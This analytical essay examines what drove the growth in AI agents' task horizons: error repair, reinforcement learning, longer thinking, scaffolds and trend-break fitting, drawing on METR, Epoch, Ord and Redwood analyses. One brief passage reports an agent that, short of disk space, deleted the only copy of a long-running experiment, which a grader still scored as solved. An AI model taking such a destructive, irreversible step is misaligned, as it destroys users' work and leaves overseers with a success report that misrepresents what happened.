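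The assumption of independence is therefore wrong, and so is the assumption that every error is fatal. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that made a mistake still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. If r is set to those shares and 1 − p to the error rates after a correct step, the formula gives a 50% length of about 82 steps in software and 16 in computer use. The error rates differ by less than a factor of two, but the lengths differ by a factor of about five, mostly because agents repair more of their mistakes in software. The calculation is crude because these are shares of runs rather than of individual errors.

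*When to Intervene?* (2026) counted individual errors and found that agents recovered by themselves from 56.8% of later errors in a run, and from 76.0% of those that were the same type as an earlier error. A repair rate of 56.8% would let agents complete tasks about 2.3 times as long as they could with no repair.

The reason for the gap between software and computer use matters more than its exact size. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but a failing test or an error message revealed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but couldn't fix it. The repair rate therefore depends partly on the feedback an agent gets, so a developer could lengthen the tasks its agent can complete by providing better tests, without changing the model.

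About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. Similarly, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes agents from 11 model families drifting gradually away from the patterns of tool use that successful runs shared. This is compatible with the gradual view, because drift, like error rates, can shrink a little with each model. But the formula only roughly describes how agents fail.

### A falling failure rate

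The philosopher Toby Ord applied a version of the sketch to METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, rather than at each step. On that assumption the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

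Under the same model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success level. METR had found almost exactly that pattern, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The failure rate therefore seems to have halved about every seven months up to early 2025. This is good evidence that steady improvement can produce exponential growth in task length, but the data mostly cover the years before developers used reinforcement learning at scale.

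Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new fit had let the rate change over the course of a task, using the curve

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ stretches or shrinks the curve. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was about 0.6 for the models and 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most on very long tasks. On a task ten times its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 6% if k were 0.6 and about 20% if k were 0.37.

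As models improved over the years, λ grew while k barely changed. Newer models had lower failure rates at every stage of a task, but the shape of the curve did not become more human. That fits the gradual view better than the idea that training gave agents a new way of getting through long tasks. It doesn't rule that idea out, because if an agent suddenly learned to repair half its errors at every stage, its failure rate would halve throughout and k would stay the same. A k below 1 also might not reflect recovery, since a mixture of tasks that suit an agent and tasks that don't can produce the same curve.

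### No very large jumps by August 2025

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the best-known judgement that reinforcement learning had not transformed the trend. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding the method might bring horizons of around eight hours by then, but METR measured GPT-5's at a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that despite large scale-ups in reinforcement learning, progress that year "didn't involve any very large jumps".

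Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 6.5, 3.9 and 3.3. Under the compounding formula, a 6.5-fold gain requires cutting the failure rate by about 85%, and a 3.3-fold gain by about 70%. So a moderately better year of ordinary improvement could explain the faster growth in 2025.

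In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that the data also fitted a step change, with a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 and then growth close to the historical rate. With so few models, it was hard to choose between the two readings. Rein made a similar point to AXRP the following month, calling it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate trend lines to 10 or 15 data points.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months for 2025, which is shorter than earlier figures. Greenblatt also revised an earlier view, admitting to having underestimated several of the models released since. The forecast of fairly steady progress had been too cautious, particularly for large software projects that are easy to test automatically.

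Greenblatt's explanation for those projects still relies on compounding. An agent with a good set of tests can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so a mistake rarely makes the whole task fail. With enough recovery, there is no upper limit on the length of task the agent can complete, and beyond some point each doubling of that length is easier than the last. The bottom rows of the repair table show the same thing. In practice, though, some mistakes can't be undone. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the grader still counted the task as solved.

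### What raised the reliability

Compounding explains how a small cause can have a large effect, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was that cause. Larger pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or better tests could each raise p or r. The rise could also be sudden. If one round of training raised the repair rate from 50% to 90%, the formula implies a fivefold jump in task length, equal to about 16 months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time.

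It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in coherence, since success depends so much on the particular task. The formula also applies when an agent fails because it can't do a step at all. If an agent can't do 1% of the steps in a kind of work, a 69-step task has about an even chance of including at least one of them. The agent can then complete longer tasks just by learning to do more of those steps.

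One comparison suggests that error repair itself improved. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed runs and found that more than a third of GPT-4's failures involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 out of 32 for o1. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but o1 was also a newer model and thought for longer before acting. To isolate the effect of the training, researchers would have to measure error repair in the same model before and after it, with the same software and the same limit on thinking.

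## The view that longer thinking and better scaffolds did most of the work

When developers trained the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning altered the models themselves, and the altered models also wrote far more before they answered. The third view gives most of the credit to the extra writing and to better scaffolds. If this view is right, progress on long tasks depends largely on how much people will pay for inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every task.

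### Splitting the gain on exam questions

In the August 2025 article *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. They fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to scores, then read off the amount that matched the reasoning model's score. They estimated that the ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much, although the estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times. This was a large gain, given that developers had probably spent less than 20% more on training.

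Ho and Berg then tried to divide the gain between training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was useful for this because users can switch off its extended thinking. They attributed roughly half the gain to each. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the half they attributed to training included some of the effect of longer thinking.

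Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published that October. Ord assumed, as Ho and Berg had, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reinforcement learning added. Ord plotted the newer model's scores at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The older model's score was slightly below the line.

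The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the training gain, since it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The climb along the line from there is the gain from longer thinking. In symbols:

training gain = f(n₀) − s₀

thinking gain = f(n₁) − f(n₀)

Here f is the fitted line, s₀ is the base model's score, n₀ is the number of tokens the base model used, and n₁ is the number the reasoning model used at its longest. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, training added 6 points, and letting the model write about 30 times as much added 28 more. The longer output therefore accounted for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%.

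A thirtyfold increase is about 4.9 doublings, so each doubling added about 5.7 points on average. By this measure, reinforcement learning raised the model's score at a fixed length by about as much as letting it write twice as long did.

| Benchmark | Training gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
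| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% is the least reliable of these figures, because a straight line can't continue past a score of 100%. Ord reports that the training gain is still much the smaller of the two when S-shaped curves are fitted instead. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, the true training gain is smaller still. But this evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, tested on answering questions rather than on long tasks.

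### The case that Ord couldn't measure

A bigger problem with reading the percentages as shares of credit is that Ord had data for only three of the four combinations of training and token count. He had the base model with few tokens and the trained model with both few and many, but not the base model with 30 times as many tokens.

Ord's data fit two explanations of the gains on MATH equally well. If the base model would also have gained 28 points when given the extra tokens, then the training adds 6 points at any length, and Ord's split is right. But if the base model would have gained nothing, because it stopped early or repeated itself, then the training adds all 34 points at the longer length, and longer thinking adds nothing without it.

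Ord acknowledges this, writing that the training taught the model "how to productively use reasoning chains up to 30 times as long". The article's argument is mainly about money. If most of the benefit of training comes through longer chains of thought, a company can't just train a smarter model once and then run it cheaply.

The little evidence on the missing combination is mixed. Ross Taylor's reinforcement-learning experiment on Llama 2 in 2023 produced a model that did no better with longer to think, so some training was not enough to make extra time useful. But *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes METR's early results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks in machine learning. METR's researchers had expected the tasks to be far too hard for models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores kept improving as the models worked for longer. Claude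 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so a model can apparently benefit somewhat from extra time without reasoning training, at least when it has tools and can see the results of its experiments.

### Bigger jobs or bigger bills

Exam questions are the same for every model, so a model that uses 30 times as many tokens on them is clearly using more tokens for each point it scores. On METR's tasks, though, agents have moved on to longer work, which would take more tokens no matter how the agents had improved.

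In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated the hourly cost of agents on longer tasks, meaning the price of a task at an agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human time. Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew with its budget. At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, but prices climbed steeply as models neared their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

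Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference spending caused part of METR's trend. But the sample was small, and Ord suspected that the OpenAI figures were too high because METR had estimated them from the price of o1.

A remark in Ord's appendix bears more directly on the training. On a similar chart that counted tokens instead of dollars, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 at small budgets, although the later models had more reinforcement learning. They did better than o1 only at larger budgets. In a finding that may be related, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress hasn't sped up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

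Ryan Greenblatt replied to the cost argument in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent's bill can grow because it is doing a bigger job or because it is spending more on the same job. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $3. If a newer agent does an eight-hour task for $24, the bill is eight times as high, but the agent still costs 3% of what the engineer would. Greenblatt thinks it is a mistake to call that inference scaling. If the newer agent instead needs $400, half of what the engineer would cost, it is succeeding by spending more on the same amount of work, and that spending can't rise much further before the engineer is cheaper.

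Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from using much more computation relative to the cost of a person's time. A likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the models probably did use much more. But the charts in Greenblatt's post used invented numbers to illustrate the idea.

Redwood Research used METR's public data to compare the cost of inference with the cost of paying a person. For each model, it looked at successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon. For recent frontier models, inference cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that share had not risen as horizons went from minutes to hours. The analysis also calculated how fast horizons would have grown if customers had refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. The doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months, whether there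 was no limit or a limit as low as one thirty-second of the human cost. A strict limit on spending would therefore have slowed progress slightly, since a doubling time of 3.0 months multiplies the horizon by 16 in a year and one of 3.3 months multiplies it by about 12.

The two analyses disagree largely because of how Ord's method treats very long tasks. As its budget rises, an agent starts to complete a few tasks much longer than its horizon, and those successes raise the fitted horizon. Ord divides the budget needed for these long tasks by the shorter horizon, which overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. Redwood put the overestimate at between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model.

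That criticism looks right, and it removes most of the evidence that hourly costs are rising. Redwood's figures have their own bias, since agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs noticeably raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail, but there was still no upward trend across models.

The ratio is also in dollars, so it can stay flat while agents use more and more computation for each hour of human work, if computation gets cheaper fast enough. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether agents are affordable than about what caused the improvement.

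### The falling price of a fixed score

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's main point, that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2, set to low effort, matched that score in December with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by something like five to ten times a year.

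Later estimates are higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score had fallen about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in under 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The pace varies a lot from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

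In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 matched the older score with less than an eighth of the tokens. On a chart like Ord's, longer thinking moves a model up along its line, but GPT-5.2 is on a higher line, which longer thinking can't explain. More reinforcement learning might explain it, but so might better pretraining. Epoch AI also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, and warns that distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in general use.

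### Same model, different scaffold

Scaffolds are easier to test than thinking time, because a researcher can keep the same model and change only the scaffold. METR did this in February 2026. Many people had assumed that its time horizon estimates were too low, because it ran most models in its own general-purpose scaffolds rather than the products Anthropic and OpenAI had worked so hard on.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its horizon in ReAct, a bare loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5's horizon in OpenAI's Codex with its horizon in Triframe, which is more elaborate than Codex. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Codex is closer to a simple loop,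 with a better file editor and much longer instructions.

METR then re-estimated the horizons on many random resamplings of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so METR's Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude Code looked as if it might be running short of tokens, so the researcher raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but its horizon barely changed.

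Some of the failures were odd. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more for the user, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. To-do lists are supposed to keep an agent on course, but here the agent followed its list at the expense of the goal. The researcher wondered whether the model had a strong drive to tick items off a list and disliked unticking them.

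Anthropic and OpenAI built these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone, so the products may help ordinary users more than they helped in this test. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might also have gained more from the Codex scaffold. The researcher thought this was plausible but doubted it would more than double the time horizon.

Even if a better scaffold doubled a model's time horizon, that gain would be small compared with the overall trend. The time horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings. METR's basic loop also hardly changed in that time. Before ReAct, METR often used a scaffold called Modular, which it describes as very similar. Scaffold improvements therefore can't explain much of the growth in METR's chart. Models do still need a scaffold, because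 a model with no way to run commands would fail most of the tasks however well it was trained.

### From hand-built strategies to learned ones

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1 and an early version of o3 with o1-ioi, a system OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The scaffold mattered a great deal in this comparison, until a later model made it unnecessary.

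To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on coding problems and added a hand-designed strategy for solving contest problems. The software split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula ranked the groups, and the system submitted the best candidates, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. OpenAI dropped nearly all of that strategy for o3.

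These are the systems' ratings on CodeForces, a competition site where a higher number means a stronger programmer:

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, model only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3, no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

The extra round of reinforcement learning on code raised o1's score by 134 points, and the hand-built strategy raised the same model's score by another 407. o3 then scored 510 points higher still without that strategy, so the larger gain from the strategy in o1 does not show that clever software beats more training.

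The results on the IOI problems are similar. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points. Choosing submissions at random would have given 156, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write gold-medal programs, but mostly lacked a good way to pick them out. Under the original limit of 50, o3 scored 396.

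Part of the reason is that o3 had learned to check its own work. On problems where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. OpenAI's engineers had built a version of this check into o1-ioi's software, but not into o3's. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something that a scaffold used to do.

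OpenAI's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning "alone" can reach this level is too strong. For each IOI problem, OpenAI still had o3 make 1,024 attempts and submitted the 50 on which the model had thought longest. That takes a lot of inference compute, even if the rule for selecting attempts is simple. OpenAI also gave no comparison of the two models' pretraining.

Developers who want the best possible score still use hand-built strategies alongside reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) returned to generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. With this method, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached the gold-medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) described a system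 that combines reinforcement learning with repeated refinement of the answer at the time of use.

### Training a model to work from its own summaries

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to measuring Ord's missing combination, using a small model and contest maths. Its method is part scaffold and part training.

The scaffold is a simple form of compaction. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens, summarises its work in a paragraph or two, and starts the next round with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, although the model never has to reason for more than 16,000 tokens at a time.

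The training teaches the model to make better use of the summaries. Wu and colleagues ran a few rounds, picked some of the summaries, and had the model make eight attempts to continue from each. Attempts that ended in the right answer received a reward, and the team used GRPO to update the model based on these rewards. A program can check the answer at the end of every round, so each round gets its own reward, which avoids much of the credit-assignment problem. The team also saved old summaries and started later training from them, so the model could practise the tenth round, for example, without first working through the previous nine.

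They started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and also trained a second copy with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. These are the scores on the November 2025 round of HMMT, a hard maths competition for school students:

| Further training | One continuous answer | Twelve rounds with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.3% | 60.2% |
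| Reinforcement learning on summaries | Not listed | 66.3% |

The scaffold and the extra thinking added 16.9 points without further training, and training the model to use summaries added another 9.6. On this test, 64% of the total gain therefore required no further training. The share was 57% on a set of science problems, 46% on AIME 2025 and 32% on a collection of olympiad questions. These shares are lower than most of Ord's percentages, as one would expect when the untrained model also gets the extra tokens.

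They probably still overstate the effect of longer thinking. Almost all of the "untrained" starting model's answers ended within 16,000 tokens, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that its developers had trained it to reason up to about that length before the experiment.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that the effects of training and thinking time depend on each other. On AIME, the second stage of training raised accuracy by 2.7 points when the model had 16,000 tokens and by 9.4 points when it had 192,000. If the two effects simply added up, those gains would be equal. Ordinary reinforcement learning showed the opposite pattern on HMMT, raising accuracy by 8.5 points in one continuous answer, helped by a longer token limit, but by only 3.5 over twelve rounds. Training a model to give better single answers doesn't automatically make it good at resuming its own work.

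Wu and colleagues also collected problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Given 256,000 tokens and the summaries, the same model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 attempts, so the scaffold alone let it solve some problems it had always failed before. The trained model solved nearly 35%.

What the model learned carried over to other scaffolds. The team tested it in two, one that merges several attempts into a better answer and another that has the model criticise and revise its answers. Even without the summaries, the trained model beat the starting model by 3.9 points in the first and 8.3 in the second. The copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the starting model in the first and 3.8 points better in the second.

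This setting is very different from that of an agent working on a program for two days. The model had no tools, and if it lost track of a maths problem it could start again without losing much, whereas an agent halfway through a migration can't. The training rewarded each round for its own answer, which discouraged rounds that only explore. It also taught the model to use summaries but not to write better ones. *QED-Nano* (2026) used the method to train a small theorem prover and found that the method made training more stable, but that in a single turn the finished model did about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

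OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that OpenAI used the same approach at a much larger scale. If so, the model's long runs may not be clearly attributable to either the training or the scaffold alone.

The parts of the third view that researchers can test separately seem to have fairly small effects on long tasks. On METR's evidence, a better scaffold might double the horizon, and probably did less than that in the products METR tried. If Redwood's figures are right, paying more for each hour of human work explains perhaps a tenth of the pace of improvement since 2024. Longer thinking matters much more, and it may account for most of the improvement on exam questions. But it works best in models that have learned to use it, and developers have taught them mainly through reinforcement learning.

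## Whether the horizon data show a break, and whether it dates from reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of longer thinking, progress should have sped up around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures. Two were METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch built the other two for this analysis, one from several maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, the coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

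For the maths index, Epoch assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' results instead of from how long humans take. Estimating all these values together puts models that took different tests on one scale.

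Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. The second was a line with at most one bend, and the third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better whether or not it is right, so Epoch scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. For METR's horizons, it started with models released up to January 2024, fitted each curve, and measured the error in its predictions over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main conclusions held when Epoch changed which models it included, and when it adjusted the data so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

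On three of the measures (ECI, METR's horizons and maths), the separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. If the other models' horizons had been doubling every seven months, the reasoning models' horizons would have doubled every 2.3 to 3.5 months.

The test guards against curves that fit the past too closely, but not against using hindsight to choose which curves to try. Someone fitting a trend in mid-2024 would not have known to sort models by whether they reason at length. After late 2024, nearly every record-setting model was a reasoning model, so the two groups also differ in age. This makes it hard to tell from a two-line fit whether reasoning models improve faster or recent models do.

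The speed-up in maths is some evidence against the view that the new training mainly taught agents to stay on course, because maths questions require neither tools nor hundreds of actions. Coherence may still be part of the explanation, since a long proof takes some persistence. But if the training had improved coherence in particular, progress on horizons should have sped up more than progress on maths, and Epoch reported roughly the same range for all three measures.

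On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. If so, this exception supports the idea that training caused the speed-up elsewhere, because progress sped up on the kinds of work developers trained models to do. It is also weak evidence that longer thinking alone was not enough to cause the speed-up, since Epoch describes limits on attempts and tools but not on thinking. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect.

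### A bend or a smooth curve

Epoch also tested whether the top-ranked curve stayed on top when some of the data were removed. It reran the comparison, dropping one model at a time or a tenth of the period at a time, and counted any curve that outperformed the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these reruns as one of the best. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves qualified, so Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate.

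A worked example shows why the curves are so hard to separate. Suppose horizons double every seven months for a year and a half, then every four months for another year and a half. On a logarithmic chart this is a line with one sharp bend. The slope changes from 1.71 doublings a year to 3, a difference of 1.29. If T is the time on each side of the bend, the parabola that follows the bent line most closely is never further from it than

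(change in slope) × T / 16

With T at 1.5 years, the difference in shape is 0.12 doublings, or about 9%. METR's error on a single model is about a factor of two in either direction, so a few dozen models are too few to detect a difference that small.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem with METR's task-level results. Moss modelled ability as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling, and all four fitted the data about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

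The forecasts differed much more than the fits did. The average forecast for when models would reach a one-month horizon was September 2028 under the straight line and November 2027 under the quadratic.

Moss fit a straight line to only the models in METR's newer dataset and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. When Moss added older models, a kink appeared that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thought a line with a break around o1 looked better by eye, but did not fit one because the computation took too long.

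Horizons have grown faster in recent years than they did before 2024, but it is much less certain whether the growth rate jumped or rose gradually. A jump would fit the view that a new kind of training arrived, while a gradual rise would fit the view that many small gains added up.

### When the pace changed

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted trends with a break and estimated when it happened. For ECI the break came in April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. For METR's horizons it came in October 2024, and progress after it was 40% faster.

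A break in October 2024 would fit the release of o1-preview, but a break in April would precede it by five months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and neither model wrote a long chain of thought before answering. If those models were already on the faster trend, longer thinking can't have started it.

An early break would not rule out reinforcement learning, though. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, and other companies may have been rewarding models for checked answers before anyone sold a reasoning model. Some observers suspected Anthropic of this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software for its time, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. If they were right, an April break would favor reinforcement learning over longer thinking as the explanation, because the models would have improved before they started thinking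 at length. But better pretraining data would explain an April break just as well.

All of this puts a lot of weight on one date, and the date is fragile. A bent line bends where the old trend and the new one cross. If the new line sits too high by an amount J, the crossing moves earlier by

J / (new slope − old slope)

The two ECI slopes differ by 7 points a year, so an error of one point moves the break by 1.7 months. METR's horizons date the break less precisely, because the slopes are closer together. A 40% speed-up shortens the doubling time from seven months to five, which raises the rate from 1.71 to 2.4 doublings a year. An error of half a doubling in the relative height of the two lines, a factor of about 1.4 in the horizon, would move the break by almost nine months. A break dated to October 2024 could easily have happened in January 2024 or the middle of 2025.

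Forum users who refitted METR's chart got a different answer from Epoch's on the same measure. They repeatedly left out models at random and recorded where the bend fell. Nine in ten of the dates were between the start of 2023 and May 2024, all before o1-preview, and the median was in late April 2024. They also found that several models without long chains of thought were already on the faster line.

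The same formula suggests a way to reconcile April with September. If o1-preview brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a bent line could not represent the jump, because it has no gap. The fit would instead reach the new level by starting the steeper slope too early. With ECI's slopes, a jump of about three points in September 2024 would put the crossing in April. That is a small jump on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch's later analysis did find a one-off jump for reasoning models. So the April date may just be the result of fitting a bent line to a September jump. This wouldn't explain why some models from the months in between seem to be on the faster line, but with so few of them it is hard to be sure that they are.

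The data from before the break are also poor. Epoch extended ECI back to December 2021 but warned that values from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the old slope is uncertain too. METR's first hint of a speed-up came in July 2025, when *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the seven-month doubling as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later revision, that possibility rested on only six data points. METR had also compared an exponential with a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and reports that the exponential fitted much better. There was therefore little sign of runaway growth half a year after o1-preview, and most of the evidence for a break comes from later models.

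### Whether the yardstick produced the bend

The bend may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and leading models were crossing it around the time of the suspected break.

Working through their model mostly removes the worry. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve f, shared by all models, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. In their simpler version, the log-odds that a model succeeds at a task of length t are

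α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and β is the same for every model. The 50% horizon is the length at which this equals zero, so that f(log₂ t) = α/β. Where f is nearly flat, a small rise in α carries the horizon a long way. They point out that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any length.

Horizons calculated this way should therefore rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, and part of that rise would be an artefact. METR's chart doesn't show the same rapid rise, because METR assumes that f is a straight line, which smooths over the flat stretch. The chart is very nearly a plot of α, which is why the rescaled ability scores match it so closely, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. A bend in METR's chart is therefore also a bend in ability, and the flat stretch can't be its main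 cause.

They also did not use release dates when estimating ability, so their method does not push the scores towards either a steady trend or a bend. But they weren't testing for a break, and they explicitly did not challenge the exponential growth.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises an objection that also applies to ability scores. Calling progress exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. A trend that is straight on one reasonable measure can bend on another, and stretching part of the axis can create or remove acceleration.

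That is true of any one measure, but comparing several gives some protection. A fault in a scale bends the trend when models reach a particular level on it, while a real change in the pace of progress should show up on different scales at about the same date. ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index use different scales, and Epoch found that reasoning models pulled ahead on all three. It would be quite a coincidence if each scale had a fault where models stood in 2024. The three are not fully independent, since ECI draws on many benchmarks and probably shares some with the maths index. Still, I doubt that uneven scales explain most of the speed-up.

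### How far the recent numbers could fall

METR's own checks point to a different problem, which is that the horizons at the top of the chart depend on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026 it tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve, and reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, by a factor of about 1.5. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

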